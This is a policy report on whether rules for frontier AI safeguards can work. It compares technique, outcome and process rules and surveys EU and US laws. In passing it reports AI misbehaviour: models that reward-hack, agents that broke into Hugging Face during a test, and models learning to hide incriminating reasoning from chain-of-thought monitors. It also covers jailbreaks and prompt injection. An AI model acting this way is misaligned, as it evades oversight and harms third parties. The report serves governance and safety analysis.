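# Can regulators write effective rules on AI safeguards when every frontier lab uses the techniques at issue?

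## What safeguard rules regulate, and the argument that they cannot work

Rules on AI safeguards are the laws, official orders and codes of practice that govern how companies train, protect and release their most advanced AI models. They apply mainly to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have their own statutes. So far these laws mostly require companies to publish their plans, document their models and report serious incidents. Some proposals would go further by banning a particular training method or keeping a model off the market until its safeguards reach a set strength.

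A common objection is that rules targeting specific methods cannot work. The frontier labs build and protect their models in much the same way, so a rule against any one method would restrict the whole industry. The strength of this objection depends on what the methods are.

### How developers build and protect a frontier model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers call these strengths weights, and they train the network by adjusting them until its output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes model development as a series of overlapping stages.

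Pretraining is the most expensive stage. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular instruction in how to use it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rule that requires a lab to undo a choice made during pretraining may force it to pay for the run again.

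Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Much fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes human raters judge the outputs, though in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Developers also train models to write out their intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This has made models much better at hard problems.

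The developer then builds the model into a product, with a chat window and access to the web and other tools, and opens it to customers. Most leading labs keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. A lab can also use a model internally before releasing it to customers.

A safeguard is any measure in training or deployment meant to keep a model from causing harm or to catch it when it does. Developers can add safeguards at each of these stages. Before pretraining, a developer can filter the data, for instance by removing papers on virology. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it is costly and error-prone at the scale of a whole training set. During fine-tuning, the developer trains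 the model to refuse dangerous requests, then tries to make the refusals hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It does this through adversarial training, which means constructing attacks and training the model to withstand them. Since the developer needs examples of an attack before it can train against it, attackers tend to stay ahead. One crowd-sourced exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

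Once the model is in use, the safeguards operate outside it. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Other monitors check the model's chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan, or look for customers whose requests form a suspicious pattern. The developer can also limit access by shutting out an abusive customer or, as the law firm BCLP notes in its summary of the EU's code of practice, by releasing a model in stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a monitor is useful only if someone responds in time by reviewing the case, restricting access or rolling the system back.

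A single lab's description of how it uses these tools can look quite modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list in the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company: training the model to decline harmful requests, a standing instruction that restates the refusal policy, and classifiers that check inputs and outputs for content related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The paper gives xAI's deployment measures a score of 19 per cent.

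No single measure is reliable, so developers layer them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a trained model at the core, classifiers around it, and monitoring of real use beyond that. The layers help, and according to developers' own figures, new models became harder to hijack between May 2024 and August 2025 with instructions hidden in the material they read. But attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded at a rate that Bengio and colleagues call relatively high.

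### Two kinds of rule

Policy debates often run together two quite different things that a government might do about all this.

A government might restrict a technique that it thinks weakens safety. The standard example concerns monitoring a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. If a developer penalises the model in training whenever this reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway, and the monitoring would lose its value. A government could forbid that kind of training. Such a ban would be a technique rule, which is a rule that requires or forbids a named method of training, design or deployment.

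Or the government might require a safeguard to meet a standard, such as a given degree of resistance to jailbreaks, and let the lab choose how. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leans toward this approach. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, signatories commit to mitigations "appropriate" for keeping their models' systemic risks acceptable. The code also touches on hidden reasoning without banning anything. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an emerging mitigation, and gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what a lab should report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

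"Every lab does it" means something different for a safeguard standard than for a technique. A technique that every lab uses is presumably useful, so banning it would take away a method that works. But when every lab falls short of a safeguard standard, the standard may require something that doesn't exist yet, and the only thing a lab could stop doing to comply is releasing the model.

### The argument in four premises

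The sceptical case runs as follows.

1. A rule on a technique needs a definition of the technique.
2. A definition wide enough to resist relabelling, so that a lab cannot escape by renaming or slightly altering what it does, covers what every frontier lab does.
3. A rule that every lab breaks will halt the field, or the government will waive it, leave it unenforced or enforce it selectively.
4. Drawing a narrower line takes technical knowledge that regulators lack.

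Therefore regulators cannot target such techniques effectively.

A broadly defined rule would affect every frontier lab, but writing a narrow one requires expertise that the government doesn't have. Safeguard standards face the same dilemma, since a standard strict enough to matter would also affect every lab, and writing a narrower one would require the same expertise.

In this report, a rule is effective if it lowers the risk, outsiders can check compliance, labs cannot easily evade it, and it leaves harmless practices alone. Judging a rule against its purpose, lawyers call it over-inclusive if it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it misses harmful conduct. A rule can be both. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally wary of technology-specific regulation, calls these problems targeting errors.

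The tests conflict. A crude numerical limit is easy to check but also easy to evade, while a flexible standard is harder to evade but requires inspectors to use judgement, and they may disagree. Sparing harmless practice is especially hard in AI because the same capability often has both good and bad uses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) observed that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. A rule doesn't have to pass any of the tests perfectly, though. Speed limits are easy to evade and catch plenty of safe drivers, yet few people conclude that governments cannot regulate driving. Showing only that a safeguard rule would sometimes be evaded therefore doesn't show that it would be ineffective.

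### Where each premise might give way

A definition seems clearly necessary, but earlier attempts to define terms for AI regulation are not encouraging. Anderljung and colleagues, who made one of the first detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI, conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, found that people used "frontier AI" to mean either models at the cutting edge or models above some level of danger, and that the two senses stop covering the same models as the field advances. Both sought to define which models a law should cover. A training technique may be even harder to define, since a lab can blend it with others or use it for only part of a training run.

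Regulators can avoid defining a technique by defining something else. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, as American law often does in finance and insurance, because rules tied to a model's traits may quickly go out of date. A rule that sets a required result also doesn't need to name the method. But someone still has to define which companies count or what test a model must pass. The alternative is to argue that some techniques can be defined. Participants disagreed about this in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a 2026 online discussion of models that reason in numbers instead of readable text. One thought the terms too vague for binding rules, while another thought that one such architecture had a precise mathematical definition.

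The claim about relabelling has more evidence, mostly from thresholds. Toner and Fist give the example of American banks, which must report transactions above $10,000, so many people split large sums into smaller ones. AI developers could avoid thresholds in much the same way. Several laws single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies a "distillation loophole" in the accounting rules that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose the legal threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, use its outputs to train a "student" with much less computation, and count only the student's share. The student might then fall below the threshold even though far more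 computation was used to produce its abilities.

Closing such gaps means widening the definition, which then covers more ordinary practice. Adversarial training, for example, is used on almost all state-of-the-art models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Sceptics of safeguard standards can cite Anthropic. In June 2026, after the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to its model Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour rather than a whole class. Anthropic had a product at stake, but its claim fits the independent evidence on attacks.

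Even so, the claim that every frontier lab uses the techniques at issue is true of some techniques and false of others. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers' approaches to technical risk mitigation vary widely, and that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings have seen little use in products. A broad definition also need not lead to a broad prohibition. Workshop participants considered defining the techniques broadly and letting companies earn an exemption, as American copyright law does by shielding online services that take down infringing material on notice. The EU code addresses relabelling differently, through a clause requiring its commitments to be interpreted in light of their purpose. This makes evasion harder but the code's application somewhat less predictable.

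Anthropic said the standard it saw in the Fable 5 order would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. A government unwilling to accept that would have to ignore the breaches or enforce the rule against only some labs, and either would damage the rule's authority. This argument holds for a rule that takes effect at once, applies in full and allows no substitutes, but few rules are like that. The EU code lets labs stage their security measures as a model's capabilities grow, and lets them replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A government could also give labs a deadline to change. One could reply, too, that if a practice is dangerous enough, stopping every lab from using it is the purpose of the rule. Sceptics of such rules can reasonably ask for evidence that any current practice is that dangerous.

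The remaining question is whether regulators know enough to draw a narrower line. Toner and Fist found through workshops in 2023 that agencies lacked capacity on AI, and on frontier AI in particular. In 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were far too few of them. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200, and they complained that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. Policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models and how well the safeguards work, Bengio and colleagues find.

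However, governments can build regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, access, tools, money and legal powers a regulator has for its task. The same drafters cited the UK's AI Security Institute as proof. It hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own head-hunters, paying well above the usual government rate and speeding up recruitment. Reporting duties can supply some of the information regulators lack. Toner and Fist suggested that an office set up only to keep a register of frontier models could grow into a more capable regulator.

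Rule-makers can also choose criteria that take less expertise to enforce. California's frontier AI statute directs the California Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, to aim for simple ones that people outside the company can verify. But simple criteria may track the danger poorly, or stop tracking it after a while. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A handful of models met that test when the AI Act passed, and the code's drafters, who had in mind some 5 to 15 companies, cited estimates that hundreds of models would meet it within a few years. LawAI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accepted that such thresholds need updating as training methods improve. The regulator still needs enough expertise to update them.

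If only the labs understand a technique, the government can catch up through hiring and disclosure. But no amount of hiring will help a regulator decide where to draw the line when the labs don't understand the technique either, and Bengio and colleagues report that best practices for safeguards are not yet established.

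## Four things a rule can require: a technique, a result, a process or duties of a company

A good deal of safety law doesn't regulate techniques. An American meat plant, for example, has to work out for itself where its product could become contaminated and how to prevent it, and federal inspectors can review its plan and records. The regulation gives examples of hazards and responses without requiring any particular response. The sceptical argument starts from the premise that a rule on a technique needs a definition of the technique, which is hard to dispute but matters only if governments have to regulate techniques.

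### Techniques, results and processes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses the meat plants as a case study and sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, acts on its plans and produces results, some of which (pollution, injuries, bad meat) affect other people. A technique rule applies to the firm's actions. An outcome rule sets a result that the firm must show by testing, and lets the firm choose the method. A process rule applies to the planning and requires the firm to identify hazards, decide how to control them, check that the controls work and keep records.

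A technique rule for cars prescribes a design feature, while an outcome rule prescribes a safety test that the car must pass. For a frontier lab, the ban on penalising a model's chain of thought would be a technique rule, and a required degree of resistance to jailbreaks would be an outcome rule. A duty to write and follow a plan for catastrophic risks would be a process rule. Of these three rules, only the ban needs to define a training technique.

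The kind of rule that suits an industry depends on what the government can find out at a reasonable cost. If it can measure the result, or something that tracks the result closely, an outcome rule will usually work best, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. If the regulator can't measure results but the firms all work in much the same way, and their technology is stable, it can identify a good method and require it everywhere, though firms then have little reason to look for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing.

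Part of this framework counts against the sceptic. If every frontier lab uses the same technique, a technique rule is easier to write, since a regulator that understands the technique at one lab understands it at all of them. But frontier AI methods are not stable, and the best ones in 2023 were no longer the best in 2025. The labs' safeguards also differ more than their training does. Results are hard to measure too, because the worst harms are rare or haven't happened, so a regulator has to test something else, such as resistance to jailbreaks, and hope that it tracks the danger.

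Process rules vary greatly in strength. A Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but it didn't require them to carry out the plans, and it kept the plans from the public. American regulators were stricter about chemical accidents after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Firms that handle dangerous chemicals must arrange compliance audits every three years, and environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a firm is following its plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't carry out the costly parts of their plans unless a regulator can get them to take the public goal seriously. They count a duty to disclose information as an elementary process rule if its purpose is to change how managers behave.

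### Deciding whom the rule covers

All three kinds of rule must specify who has to obey them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie paper, addresses this question by proposing to regulate companies instead of models. The law would cover a company if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier systems.

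Such a trigger determines who is covered but not what they must do, so a legislature could combine it with a technique, outcome or process rule. Ball's draft federal statute, for example, would impose transparency duties on only the largest developers. A duty on a company can also cover work unrelated to any one model's properties, such as protecting the company's algorithmic secrets or watching for an employee who might sabotage a safety system.

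Ball and Ramakrishnan's case rests largely on how poorly compute thresholds have kept up with changes in AI. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The number was a rough proxy that supporters meant to cover the generation after GPT-4, and no research had found that models become dangerous at that point. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did better when it had more computing time for each answer, and a threshold on training doesn't count that time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered. Essentially every other frontier company copied o1's approach within months.

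Training compute has become harder to count. Regulators have to decide whether the total includes the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart from an earlier point. They also have to decide whether the law covers a small model built to an improved neural network design that a covered model produced. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each of these questions has several defensible answers, that two states may choose different ones, and that labs will arrange their compute accounting to stay below the threshold.

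A fixed threshold is also likely to cover too many models, because more of them pass it as computing gets cheaper. An essay in Lawfare argues that many more models than legislators intended have already passed the threshold or soon will. A regulator with few technical staff would then spend time on companies the rule was not meant to cover.

LawAI, a legal research group, still prefers compute thresholds to company thresholds for now, as long as lawmakers combine them with other criteria. It argues that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute does best on these requirements combined. This seems a fair defence of compute as one criterion among several, but the example of o1-mini makes compute hard to defend as the only one.

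American states have combined the two. SB 53, California's 2025 law, uses the 10<sup>26</sup> figure to define a frontier model but applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar training threshold, a $100 million minimum for computing costs, and coverage of distilled models. In March 2026, New York dropped the cost minimum and the distillation clause to match California's wording. The change made compliance simpler for companies operating in both states, but it also removed a clause that would have narrowed the distillation loophole.

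A trigger based on company size would miss a small firm that found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete" for the wider problems of the technology market, such as concentration and surveillance. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

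### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Rules also differ in how specific they are. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must fine-tune their models using human feedback. The specific rule is easier to enforce than the principle and gives developers more certainty about what is required, but it can go out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. The principle still applies when methods change.

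They went through nine safety practices and asked how specific the law should be about each. Lawmakers can already list the categories of information that developers should report, but they advise against naming methods for preventing misuse. Most work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on human feedback, and by 2024 new research suggested that it might be better to intervene on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour. A statute that required the older method would have locked developers into it. They suggest that standards bodies instead set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks, which is an outcome rule. They are even more cautious about training data, because a standards body may lack both the expertise and the access to know which data cause problems.

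Their overall recommendation is to begin mostly with principles, supervise closely, build up regulatory capacity urgently, and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. The supervision they have in mind is intrusive. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deployment, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the labs' offices. The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

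- A. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- B. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- C. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- D. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- E. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- F. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
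- G. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a regime with more specific rules might be better. It could list the permitted training procedures, forbid particular capabilities or cap the compute a developer may use. They point out that American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction to the one they recommend, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later moving towards principles.

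### How the assumptions have held up

The chapter appeared before any of the current frontier laws took effect, and some of its assumptions now look weaker for one class of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, observes that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have become documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. This supports the claim that the risks change quickly, but they are also no longer so poorly understood, at least where an agent breaks out of a test.

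The countermeasures are not new either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital-rights group that is usually wary of new technology laws. Its *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) concludes from reports on the Hugging Face incident that long-standing security practices could have prevented or limited it. Its examples are better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which means running software in a sealed-off environment. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), published in November, likewise argues that the best practices already exist, although the problem may feel new because AI is involved.

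The US government has since written some of them down. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, run it on infrastructure they discard after one use, and route its traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses. They should be able to shut it down fast, and should expect it to find and exploit any misconfiguration. The practices are voluntary, but a legislature could turn several of them into technique rules without much rewriting. So for containment, it is now hard to maintain that good practice is too immature to specify (assumption B) or that regulators can't write the details.

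These documents don't show how to make a model withstand jailbreaks or how to keep its written reasoning honest. Less has changed on those problems since 2024. *Trust but Verify* still describes frontier companies as holding much of the relevant expertise, which supports assumption C. The remedies for the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, came from ordinary computer security.

The assumption about incentives (D) has become easier to defend. The labs are among the best-resourced technology companies in the world, and if the Electronic Frontier Foundation is right, they failed to apply familiar precautions. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that whistleblowers and even chief executives now say the race needs guardrails. The implications for the form of the rules are less clear because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, a company that won't apply a principle in good faith may also game a specific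 rule.

Government expertise (E) is growing, but the pool of experts is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The claim that regulators judge practices better than they write rules (F) has had little testing. SB 53 depends on that claim, and a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still see a need for California to settle how detailed a company's safety framework should be. Until it does, state officials can see whether a company has published a framework but have little basis for calling it inadequate.

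Whether developers can cope with vague law (G) depends on their resources. Google can pay lawyers to interpret a principle, but a start-up that crosses a compute threshold probably can't. A regime of broad principles therefore needs a coverage rule that excludes small firms.

This evidence favours specific rules for containing AI agents during tests. For training methods, it favours outcome rules where a decent test exists and principles otherwise. Schuett and colleagues allow for such a mixture, since they never argued that every requirement should be equally detailed.

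### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. These are process rules, and none of them specifies a training method. However, the duty to mitigate would work more like an outcome rule if the AI Office set a level of risk that a model must not exceed.

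A rule that doesn't specify a technique still needs definitions. The reporting duty covers "serious incidents", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that its effect depends on what counts as one. Too narrow a definition would defeat the duty's purpose, which is to tell the regulator about dangers it wouldn't otherwise know to look for. The American agencies that wrote the ten practices tried to define a similar term, "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term), as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent with a hidden instruction, because the agent was following an instruction. An investigator could apply this definition from logs without knowing how the model was trained.

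The EU's code of practice gives more detail on safety measures. It lists mitigations ranging from filtering the training data to giving customers access in stages, and each signatory chooses what is appropriate. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available, and places the state of the art beyond that, at the forefront of research. A lab that only matches its competitors could therefore fall short under the code's wording.

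SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. RAISE takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a third law, with annual audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They are process rules too, though their disclosure duties come close to the elementary kind.

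The vetoed SB 1047 was stronger because it would have required developers to have a safety plan and also to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued if they failed to take that care and harm resulted. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release or a means of shutting down a dangerous system, but none had become law by late November 2026.

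So the frontier laws now in force do not directly test the sceptic's argument. They show that legislatures can regulate frontier labs without defining a training technique, but there is not yet evidence from them that doing so makes the models safer.

### A technique defined by its effect

The AI Act does ban some techniques outside its chapter on general-purpose models. Article 5 prohibits certain practices for AI systems of any size, the first of which concerns manipulation. The European Commission originally proposed to cover only "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text is broader because the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques.

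A ban on every manipulative technique would be unworkable, since advertising, political campaigning and the design of most apps involve some manipulation, so the drafters added conditions. The article applies only to techniques that work "beyond a person’s consciousness" or are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and only if they have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it. The technique must also distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

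The article thus names a broad family of techniques, then narrows the ban according to their effects. A company can't avoid the ban by renaming its technique, because the test is what the technique does to people. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate. Most ordinary practice falls outside it. For instance, the Commission's guidelines don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself.

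This is a counterexample to the sceptical argument's second premise, that any definition wide enough to resist relabelling must cover what the whole industry does. A rule on AI training could use the same structure. It might forbid training that penalises a model's written reasoning where the training materially reduces an overseer's ability to detect misbehaviour, and allow other uses of the same method.

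If a rule bans a result, somebody has to prove the effect. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* has a long section explaining the components of the manipulation ban. Applying the terms "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" takes judgement, as does working out what a person would otherwise have decided. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a consumer was misled, but none of deciding whether a training run made a model's reasoning less informative. A regulator would need a test it could trust to establish that.

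### Who sets the bar

One objection to open-ended duties is that they let the labs set their own standard. A company that writes its own safety framework and decides which risks are acceptable can comply with a process rule by promising very little. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns of a related problem in Washington, that a weak federal standard written by industry would work as a moratorium by blocking stricter state laws. SB 53 raises a similar worry because it trusts companies to design their own practices, and unless the state checks those practices with some rigour, the law relies on that trust alone.

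The usual reply is that the alternative goes out of date too quickly. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, said this of a California law within days of its passage, although that law only creates a framework for independent organisations to test models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that legislators can't forecast technology reliably enough to write statutes aimed at particular technological threats, and that early laws have hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and capture of the regulator by the industry. It concludes that the law shouldn't try to keep up with technology at all.

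Compute thresholds are good evidence for the milder version of this claim, since one design became much less useful within about a year of its proposal. But only rules that depend on how AI companies currently build their models go out of date this way. The advice to restrict what a program can reach on a network is decades old and still sound, even when the program is an AI agent. A legislature can also put a principle in the statute and leave the details to an agency, which can revise them without a new vote.

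Outsiders can set the standard for some of what AI labs do, even though the labs know the most about AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation proposes legislation to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security. The proposal is open-ended, but the meaning of "unreasonable" would come from computer security, a profession that existed before the labs and doesn't answer to them. Model training has no comparable outside profession yet, so the objection that the labs would set their own standard still mostly holds there.

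### Models that never leave the lab

Many safety rules apply when a product is released. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption makes sense for most products, which are unlikely to harm the public while they are still in a laboratory, but an AI agent can break into another company during testing, as OpenAI's did.

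A lab can also keep a model for its own use for months, or never release it, while the model writes the lab's code and helps build its successor. A requirement to pass a safety test before deployment would not cover this internal use. The code of practice calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, but there is only a weak legal basis for applying this to a model that the company never intends to sell in Europe.

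California's law, SB 53, is better on this point. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments. The ten voluntary practices from NIST and its partners deal specifically with training and evaluation, and include a risk assessment before a training run starts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation writes about developers who run dangerous tests as well as those who sell dangerous products.

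Regulating the company makes the gap easier to close. A duty that begins when a developer's spending passes a threshold applies before any particular model exists, so it can cover the training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are also hardest to detect. *Trust but Verify* lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California has yet to address, and most of that research would take place inside the labs.

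A rule against a training technique would run into the same difficulty, because a lab uses the technique before there is a product to inspect. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need access to the lab's training records or a test that can detect the technique in the finished model.

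## Which training practices hide a model's reasoning

Critics who want to restrict an AI training technique most often choose one that hides a model's reasoning. These techniques are a good test of the sceptical argument's second premise, that a definition broad enough to stop labs from escaping it by renaming a technique covers what every frontier lab does. Several quite different practices can make reasoning harder to read. A lab may adopt some deliberately, but others are accidents or side effects of making a model more capable.

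### Why overseers want to read the reasoning

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, a type of neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes numbers up through a stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can't go back down to a lower one, which limits how many steps of reasoning fit between one token and the next. The model gets past this limit by writing intermediate results into its chain of thought and reading them back as input.

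*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit is useful for safety. The paper has about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the paper, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on a sufficiently hard task, and people can usually understand what it writes because it learned to write from human text. A model planning something harmful and complicated would therefore have to write down some of its reasoning, though not necessarily the incriminating part.

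On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in this reasoning too, but it is less dependable than reasoning a model must write out to complete a task. The model might stop writing it out if it detected that someone was reading it.

The monitor is usually another AI model, and the signs it looks for can be obvious. Models that cheat or sabotage often write phrases such as "Let's hack" as they do it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes an experiment during the training of the company's most advanced model at the time. An older model, GPT-4o, checked for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work) in coding tasks. GPT-4o performed much better when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

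Investigators also use a model's reasoning after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence that a model is safe. Some dangerous actions take little reasoning, so a monitor might miss them. Still, experts seem to trust chains of thought more than they used to. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

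A model's reasoning is informative largely because of how labs now train models. In reinforcement learning, labs generally score the final answer and not the reasoning, so the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. It may therefore state an intention in its reasoning that the lab would penalise in the answer. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on training choices that labs could change.

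### Scoring the reasoning

Grading a model's chain of thought during training is the most direct way to make it unreliable, and the standard example of a technique rule would forbid this. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company's earlier research showed that a model can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models.

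The industry has a milder norm to the same effect. In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The forum also declined to recommend that labs publish their models' raw reasoning, because publication would pressure labs to clean it up.

Both the forum and Korbak and colleagues allow for a possible exception, process supervision, in which a lab rewards the model for reasoning well, for example by checking that each step is valid. This might make models safer and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably use it if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made its reasoning only slightly harder to monitor.

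The known cases at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents. OpenAI built an automated system to search its training runs and found that graders (language models that score transcripts) had seen the chain of thought in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, largely agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

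Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the incidents from Anthropic's own reports. While Anthropic was training its Mythos model, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, and a miscommunication had exposed reasoning from Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

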